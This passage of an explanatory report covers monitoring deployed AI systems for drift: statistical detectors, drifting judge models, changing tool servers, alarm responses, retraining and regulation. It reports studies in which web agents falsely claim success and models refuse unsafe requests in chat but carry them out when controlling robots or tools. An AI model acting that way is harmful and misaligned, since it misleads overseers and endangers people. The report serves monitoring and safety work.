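3. **Update.** The total wealth becomes M_t = (1 + M_{t−1}) × (1 + λr_t), where λ is the size of the bet, set at 0.5 in the experiments.
4. **Decide.** As with other e-detectors, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches the chosen false-alarm interval, counted in cases.

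If the new case scores 0.9 and the calibration set averages 0.4, the return is 0.5 and the bet multiplies the wealth by 1.25. The bettor may change the classifier before every case because, as long as the calibration average is accurate, no classifier has a positive expected return on healthy data. The bettor must not see the calibration set, because it could then pick a classifier whose scores happen to be low there and expect to gain even on healthy data.

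The false-alarm guarantee is only approximate. In simulations with target intervals of up to 10,000 cases between false alarms, 30 stored cases were enough to keep the average interval above the target, but a much longer target would need many more stored cases. For example, if a fixed score has a standard deviation of 0.22, the average of 30 cases is typically wrong by 0.04. If that average is too low by 0.04, wealth grows by about 1.4% per healthy case and typically passes the fraud team's threshold of 7.3 million in under a thousand cases.

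Zhou and colleagues compared two main kinds of bettor. One trains its classifier on embeddings, and the other uses concepts, which are yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model. The model lists key phrases for each case, software groups the phrases into topics, and the model writes questions about the topics whose frequency has changed most. A combined monitor averages the wealth of the two bettors. The comparison also included fixed monitors, which used either a direction of change chosen in advance or the distance from the centre of the healthy data.

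| Data | What changed | Order of detection, fastest first |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambience, from 52% to 88% | Concepts, combined, embeddings, fixed |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills, from 17% to 64% | Combined, concepts, then embeddings and a fixed monitor aimed at yellow bills |
| Bird photographs | White crowns, from 30% to 95% | Combined and concepts, closely followed by embeddings, with fixed monitors far behind |
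| Doctors' edits to AI-drafted clinical notes | An update to the note-writing system | Combined and embeddings, then concepts, then fixed |

On the reviews, the concept monitor detected the change only slightly later than a monitor given the change's true direction. A fixed monitor for ambience did poorly, even though its designers had correctly guessed that ambience would change, because a written description of a change may not match the direction in which the embeddings move.

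The clinical notes came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a vendor updated the system in February 2026. The update changed the drafts in many ways at once, which suits embeddings better than a short list of questions, but the hospital's AI team found the concepts more useful. In one run, the share of drafts with unneeded non-clinical material fell from 93% to 60%. The alarm was correct that the drafts had changed, but many of the doctors said the update had improved their notes.

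The method assumes that cases are independent, that healthy cases all come from one distribution, and that the calibration set is a random sample of it. Notes by the same doctor or about the same patient are not independent, so they could cause more false alarms. The language model that answers the concept questions must also stay the same, which a team renting it from a provider can't ensure. Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms on healthy data only for the monitors without a language model, and argue that the result also applies to monitors with one. Running the concept monitor cost a median of $13.59 per stream of at most 250 clinical notes.

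### When the judge changes

A language model that grades another model's outputs is called a judge. A fall in the scores it gives can mean that the judge has changed rather than the outputs.

Even if a judge stays the same, it can come to agree less with human evaluators when the cases it scores change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift. For example, a judge that accurately scores replies about refunds may be poor at scoring replies about a new subscription service. In the paper's experiments, rewriting the judge's instructions could restore the lost agreement.

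Replacing the judge with a newer version can also change its scores and rankings. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. A team can correct a uniform shift by recalibrating, but 37% of the proposals in the top 30% also changed, and adjusting the old scores cannot recover a changed order.

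The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote comments specific to each one. Its average score rose, so a monitor of the average would have shown an improvement even though the scores had lost nearly all their information. On code reviews, the same version still distinguished good work from bad. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on cases from the team's own field before relying on it.

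*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns the regrading of stored answers into a continuous check on the judge. The stored answers, called anchors, have fixed human scores, so if the gap between the human scores and the judge's scores changes, the judge must have changed. An e-process tracks this gap. If it raises an alarm before the main quality monitor does, or soon after, the team concludes that the judge has drifted.

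With 200 anchors, one of which was rescored after every five live outputs, the method detected a switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. The median delay was about 500 outputs. With only 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on answers and 4 of 60 on summaries. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it could also set off the main monitor. When Li's rule waited 300 outputs before attributing a change to the product, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on answers and in all 120 on summaries. A common alternative, a significance test repeated on a rolling window, gave false alarms on 75% of answer streams in which nothing had changed.

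Anchors cannot reveal the kind of drift that *PromptOps* describes, because a judge that fails on new kinds of cases may score the old ones as well as ever. Detecting it requires people to label recent outputs. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people rated about 300 explanations a week, with extra weight on newer titles. The judge had to agree with the majority of raters about as well as individual raters did. It passed every week, yet reviewers repeatedly found kinds of failure that the agreement scores did not show. Each week's sample was also fairly small, so an agreement rate of 85% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

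If the labelled outputs are a random sample, prediction-powered monitoring can use them to correct the judge's scores. Monitors also need to test each topic separately. In Li's tests, this caught a mild decline in one topic that a monitor pooling all topics never detected. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports a similar pattern across versions of Claude. Code for database queries and logins remained stable, while performance on tasks that required a strict output format got worse. The trial had only 25 prompts, each run three to five times.

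### Tools and websites that change

An agent may also fail because its surroundings have changed since release. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Over 12 weeks, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. In a separate collection of published server code, developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

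Liu and colleagues then had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers and tested agents on the old and new versions. GPT-5.4's task scores fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools lowered scores, while removing redundant ones made little difference. The changes were simulated and both models are several months old, so the size of the drop may differ for current agents.

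Training an agent on one version of its environment can make it perform worse on other versions. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) presented the same tasks and data on websites in six designs from different eras. A small model trained only on the oldest design completed 23.0% of tasks on that design and 9.7% on a modern one. Without that training, it completed 22.0% on the oldest and 18.8% on the modern one. After training on five designs, it completed 29.7% on the remaining one.

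Many of these failures are easy to detect. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) renamed parameters, left outdated examples in tool descriptions and added similar-looking tools. Of the 67 failures these changes caused in their main tests, 65 involved an invalid or incomplete request to a tool, which a simple format checker can catch. When the model received the checker's error report and tried again, it recovered 52 of them. The share of invalid requests is therefore a signal that is easy to compute and requires no outcome data.

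A format checker does not detect when a tool starts handling the same valid request differently. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes tool releases that accept the same request as before but change where data goes or who can see it. Agents are also poor at noticing such problems. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. *StressWeb* (2026) warns that web agents facing a changed interface may stop early and confidently report success, so an agent's report does not establish that it completed the task.

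An agent's behaviour can be more informative, much as a longer holding period can be a warning sign for a trader. In *StressWeb*, the share of runs in which an agent took the same action twice in a row rose from 58% on normal websites to 96% under one kind of change. The shop could track these repeats, along with the number of steps per task and the share of tasks that end in a refund. It could also store every tool's version and description, and run a few tasks with known results each day in a test account.

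Reference answers also go out of date. *WebFovea* (2026) tested an agent on 100 tasks on live websites. For 13 of them, the reference answer no longer matched the site, because the site's data had changed or used a different definition. A team that scored the agent against the old answers would see its score fall even if the agent had not become worse. *WebFovea* suggests storing a dated screenshot with each answer, so that a reviewer can check whether the site or the agent has changed.

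### Safe behaviour that does not carry over

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but this learned regularity can also fail when the model gets a new kind of task. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven advanced models five unsafe requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when asked for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of the models also controlled a real robot by directing the position of its grippers, and they refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of its trials on the real robot.

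Missing information doesn't explain the whole gap. For the burner and two other tasks, models given a list of the objects refused most requests to write a plan for a robot, but refused none when they had the same list and controlled the robot themselves. The study is small, with one wording per task. Some refusals also depended on a model's uncertainty about what an object was, so the figures don't purely measure its willingness to do harm.

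The same gap exists in software. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted whether it would carry out an unsafe action through a tool. In some cases, models carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) suggests a reason. Models imitated a safe teacher and an unsafe one about equally well on training tasks, but had much more difficulty extending the safe teacher's behaviour to new tasks. An agent may therefore be competent at a new task before it is safe at it, and measuring its success rate would not reveal the problem.

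A baseline measured in chat does not apply to an agent with tools. If a chatbot starts issuing refunds, the shop should treat it as a new deployment, with a new baseline and separate results for each tool.

### Rare, severe failures

Some failures are so harmful that even a very low rate matters. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records in 1 of every 100,000 interactions, and an update raises this to 1 in 10,000. A team that reviews 100,000 interactions should expect one failure at the old rate and ten at the new one. If it raises an alarm at five or more, the chance of a false alarm is 0.4% and the chance of detecting the increase is 97%. If it reviews only 10,000 interactions after the update, it has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. At 100 reviews a month, reaching 100,000 would take more than 80 years.

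A record without failures is also weak evidence. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean reviews is (1 − p)^n. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. After 3,000 clean reviews, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a service with a million daily interactions. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean reviews. The bound assumes a random sample of a size chosen in advance and reviewers who catch every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

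Monitors of average performance do much worse. Suppose a judge scores interactions from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The tenfold rise in severe failures lowers the average score by less than 0.0001, and the judge would have to score about 20 million interactions before the drop equalled two standard errors. Trading monitors have the same weakness. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes earns a steady premium until a crash comes. If crashes become four times as likely, its returns in quiet years stay the same, so neither its Sharpe ratio nor its drawdown shows the added risk.

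The team can review fewer interactions by choosing the most suspicious ones. Suppose an automatic filter flags 1% of interactions and catches 90% of the severe failures. Reviewing about 1,100 flagged interactions then gives the same expected counts, one failure before the update and ten after it. But designers usually build such filters around known failures, so the team also has to review a random sample of the unflagged interactions. The 3/n bound still applies to that sample.

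Another approach is to measure how close a model comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces a harmful output, even if the model has never actually produced it. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. If Q(n) is the probability of harm that only 1 in n queries exceeds, they find that

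−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities. Suppose that −ln Q is 10 for the riskiest query in 100 and 7 for the riskiest in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies it by 0.7, so for the riskiest query in 100,000 it is 3.4. The probability of harm rises from 0.005% to about 3%.

In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some were very far off, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The method also relies on future queries resembling the test queries. A team could repeat the forecast each month on recent queries to see whether the risk is rising, but the forecast would not cover kinds of requests users have not yet made.

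## Deciding what to do after an alarm

Official advice on what to do after an alarm is scarce. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a workshop participant who found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

Suppose the fraud classifier judges 1,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. It makes 50 errors a day when it works and 100 when it has failed. Last year's classifier makes 80, a simple rule makes 120, and human reviewers are as accurate as the healthy classifier. The team's options then compare as follows:

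| Response | Extra errors a day if the alarm is false | Cost of each day's delay if the model has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | 0 | The failed model goes on making 50 extra errors a day |
| Reduce use: send a random fifth of payments to people | 0, but 200 reviews to pay for | 10 errors |
| Let last year's classifier decide while the current one runs in parallel without effect | 30 | 20 errors |
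| Fall back to the simple rule | 70 | None, because the rule makes 20 more errors than the failed model |
| Retrain | 0 if the new model is as good | 50 errors |
| Withdraw the model and approve every payment | 150 | None, because approving everything doubles the errors |

Retraining offers the largest gain, but the recent outcomes it needs take six weeks to arrive. A failed classifier left in use for those six weeks makes about 2,100 extra errors. Switching to last year's classifier in the meantime reduces that to about 1,260, and running the current one in parallel shows whether it recovers. Withdrawal makes no sense in this example, but it can be right when a single mistake does serious damage, as with an agent that deletes customers' records.

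### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a company runs 1,000 models and 10% of them fail in a year. Its monitors catch 80% of the failures but also raise alarms on 5% of the healthy models. That makes 80 real alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of alarms are real. If only 2% of models failed, the same monitors would raise 16 real alarms and 49 false ones, so 25% would be real. For comparison, Morgan Stanley's CUSUM alarms on fund managers were right about half the time.

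Switching to a replacement reduces the expected number of errors if the probability that the model has failed is greater than

(replacement's error rate − healthy error rate) / (failed error rate − healthy error rate)

For last year's classifier this is (8 − 5) / (10 − 5), or 60%. At 64%, switching saves an average of only 2 errors a day, so the team loses little by taking a few days to gather more evidence. It could audit 300 recent payments that were not used to raise the alarm, and treat the classifier as failed if it finds 22 or more errors. A healthy classifier has about a 5% chance of making at least that many, and a failed one about 95%. The probability that the classifier has failed rises to 97% if it fails the audit and drops to 8% if it passes. Re-examining the data behind the alarm would help less, because any bad luck that caused a false alarm is still in those data.

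The same formula works with costs in place of error rates. If a failed model would cost $100,000 a day and pausing it costs $2,000, the company should pause it as soon as the probability of failure passes 2%.

### Alarms from many subgroups

A bank might monitor the classifier separately for 200 subgroups of payments, such as countries or types of shop. If the monitors are independent and each gives one false alarm in 20 years, the bank gets ten false alarms a year.

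To return to one false alarm in 20 years overall, each monitor must average 4,000 years between false alarms. Lengthening this interval adds relatively little detection delay, because the interval grows exponentially with the alarm threshold while the delay grows roughly linearly. Suppose each subgroup has five known outcomes a day, and the error rate in one of them rises from 5% to 10%. The longer interval then increases the average delay from 55 days to 106, according to the CUSUM formulas.

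The bank can also divide its allowance of false alarms unequally among subgroups. If it gives half to the ten most important subgroups, the delay is 84 days for those ten and 112 days for the other 190.

For scheduled reviews, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flagged subgroups that are healthy, for example to 10%. With 200 subgroups, the team ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 10% × k/200, and flags the first k subgroups. A subgroup that fails alone needs a p-value of 0.05% or less, but if 20 fail together, 1% is enough. The method therefore suits changes that affect many subgroups at once. The limit holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence.

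### Cutting capital as confidence falls

As an alternative to a yes-or-no decision, Robot Wealth recommends that traders estimate the probability that a strategy still has an edge and reduce the position as that probability falls.

The strategy in the running example has an average excess return of 10% a year if it works and zero if it has failed, with a volatility of 10% either way. At the start of the year, the trader thinks there is a 90% chance that it works. The strategy then loses 5%.

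1. That return is 1.5 standard deviations below the average for a working strategy, but only 0.5 below the average for a failed one. Under the normal distribution, it is 0.37 times as probable if the strategy works.
2. The odds that the strategy works were 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.37 gives 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%.
3. The trader cuts the position from 90% of its full size to 77%.

If one in ten working strategies fails each year, the probability that the strategy still works is 69% at the start of the next year. Another 5% loss lowers it to 45%.

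A standard result supports making the cuts proportional. The position that maximises long-run growth is the expected excess return divided by the variance, and the expected return here is 10% times the probability that the strategy works. If a failed strategy loses 2% a year through trading costs, the expected return is negative when that probability is below 17%, and the trader should stop altogether.

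Gradual cuts reduce the harm from abandoning a strategy that still works or keeping one that has stopped working, but don't eliminate it. At 77% of full size, the trader gives up 2.3 points of expected yearly return if the strategy still works, and takes 77% of the risk with no expected return if it doesn't. Abandoning a working strategy appears to be the worse mistake in Robot Wealth's example, because it gives up growth of about 8% a year. At the example's 20% volatility, compounding shrinks the capital in a strategy with no edge by only about 2% a year. Robot Wealth argues that keeping the failed strategy is worse because losses compound, but this is true only if the strategy loses money on average or ties up capital that could earn more elsewhere.

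### Algorithms that shift weight among models

Machine learning has a formal relative of this rule, called prediction with expert advice. The "experts" are competing models, each with a weight. In the Hedge algorithm, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, every outcome changes each weight as follows:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The loss might be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, and η sets how fast the weights change. The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the loss is instead the negative logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the outcome, and η is 1, the update is Bayes' rule. The trader's update is a case with two experts, "it works" and "it has failed".

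Hedge has a guarantee that holds however the data arise. If the fraud team picks a model for each payment at random, in proportion to the weights, and sets η correctly, its expected number of errors over T payments exceeds that of the best of the N models by at most √(T × ln N / 2). For three models and 10,000 payments, the limit is about 74 errors.

The guarantee compares Hedge with the best single model over the whole period, so Hedge can be slow to respond to a late failure. After working normally for 100,000 payments, the current classifier has made 3,000 fewer errors than last year's. If its error rate then rises to 10%, its lead shrinks by only two errors per 100 payments and takes another 150,000 payments to disappear.

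Herbster and Warmuth's Fixed Share algorithm (1998) solves this by having each model pass a small share of its weight to the others after every outcome. With two models, an η of 0.03 and a share of 1 in 10,000, last year's classifier overtakes the failed one after roughly 2,500 payments. However, last year's classifier also classifies about a tenth of payments while the current one still works, which adds about 3 errors a day. Both algorithms require knowing how every model would have done on every payment. For the fraud team, the weights would be six weeks out of date, and blocked payments would often have no outcome.

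### When partial use of an AI system is possible

After an alarm, a trader can halve the risk by halving the position. A hospital can let the model judge some patients and have doctors judge the rest, although it cannot scale down an individual diagnosis.

Choosing the right cases for human review matters more than choosing many. In the three-group example, the fraudsters' trick raised the error rate in group C to 40% and the total to 10.5%. The total falls to 3.5% if reviewers with a 5% error rate take over group C, which is a fifth of payments, but only to 9.4% if they take over a random fifth. Dolin and colleagues propose a similar approach in medicine. Once tests confirm that performance has fallen, the team identifies the affected subgroup, collects new labels there and recalibrates the model. Sending reviewers the cases on which the model is least confident is less reliable, because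 the model can be confident but wrong about a new kind of fraud.

If the model is an agent, the team can limit what it is allowed to do as well as which cases it handles. The shop's agent could keep answering questions and drafting refunds while an employee approves each payment.

Partial use requires enough reviewers and enough time. At ten minutes a case, 200 reviews a day would occupy more than four full-time employees, and no reviewer can keep up with decisions that must be made in milliseconds. Partial use is also a poor response to severe failures. If an agent deletes a customer's records in 1 of every 10,000 interactions, halving its use would still leave half the deletions. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot reduce other people's use of it. One participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called such models "impossible to retract".

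### How retraining goes wrong

There may be too little new data to retrain on it alone. Suppose 4% of 4,000 older payments at one type of shop were fraudulent, compared with 4 of 40 recent ones. A model trained only on the recent payments would estimate a fraud rate of 10%, with a standard error of almost 5 points. If fraud rates at such shops typically move by 2 points between periods, the best weighted average of the old and recent rates gives the recent rate 15% of the weight, which produces an estimate of 4.9%.

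The new data may also come from a regime that is about to end. A model retrained on Black Friday outcomes would go into use after the holiday patterns had ended, so the team should also test it on data from ordinary months.

Finally, the data may contain the effects of the model's own decisions. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, the classifier's mistakes become training labels. In the earlier example of a fault that made the classifier too strict, 12.5% of those labels would be wrong before the fault and 53% after it, and a model retrained on them would learn to be too strict as well. Leaving out blocked payments would instead make the model too lenient. The bank can avoid both problems by letting through a random share of the payments it would block and giving them extra weight in training, as it does for audits.

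### Rules fixed before the alarm

A team can plan its response to an alarm more calmly before it has losses to explain. The team running the fraud classifier might decide that engineers replay stored inputs within a day of an alarm, that auditors check 300 payments within three days, and that last year's classifier takes over if the auditors find 22 errors or miss the deadline. The plan should also name someone outside the team who can stop the model. At AXA Rosenberg, the co-founder who learned of the coding error told colleagues to keep quiet about it.

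Before reinstating the repaired classifier, the team should check that it handles the cases the old one got wrong and does no worse on older cases, then run it in parallel on live payments. If its true error rate is 5%, the team needs about 3,300 outcomes for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 6%. Each new attempt requires new test cases. Even then, if five inadequate candidates each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 23%.

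Traders would have to wait years for comparable proof, so they can restore capital gradually, using the same rule. If the strategy with a 45% probability of working gained 15% in the following year, that probability would rise to 65%, after allowing for the chance of a new failure.

### What authorities ask for

The EU AI Act's *Chapter IX* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release under a written plan, so that they can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The European Commission was due to issue a binding template for the plan by February 2026. In July, the European Union (2026) replaced that requirement with one for guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027.

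The same amendment postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list includes credit scoring but exempts fraud detection.

The start date for monitoring is less clear, because the postponement covers Chapter III of the Act and the monitoring duty is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as applicable since August 2, 2026 for AI in regulated products. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter, so the duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply. The Act applies to systems already on the market by then only after a significant change to their design,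 although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A provider with an older model will therefore want to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

The US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets manufacturers of medical AI submit planned changes, including retraining, for approval together with the device. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and its likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. According to an earlier edition of the guidance, the FDA expects the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria in advance. Releasing a retrained model that fails them would depart from the plan and probably require a new application. The guidance is not binding, but departing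 from an authorised plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

US banks have a looser framework. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced guidance from 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. When a model stops performing as expected, the guidance suggests an overlay (a manual correction to the model's output), an adjustment or redevelopment. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance covers conventional machine learning, such as the fraud classifier, but excludes generative AI and agents.

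NIST's report lists what monitoring teams lack but sets no requirements. Rao and colleagues drew the list from three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants wanted performance baselines and thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review or correction. They also asked who is responsible for fixing a problem and who has the power to act on a finding. The report leaves open how often to re-evaluate a model, when to stop, and how frequent interventions affect drift detection. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, so practitioners may have filled some of these gaps since.
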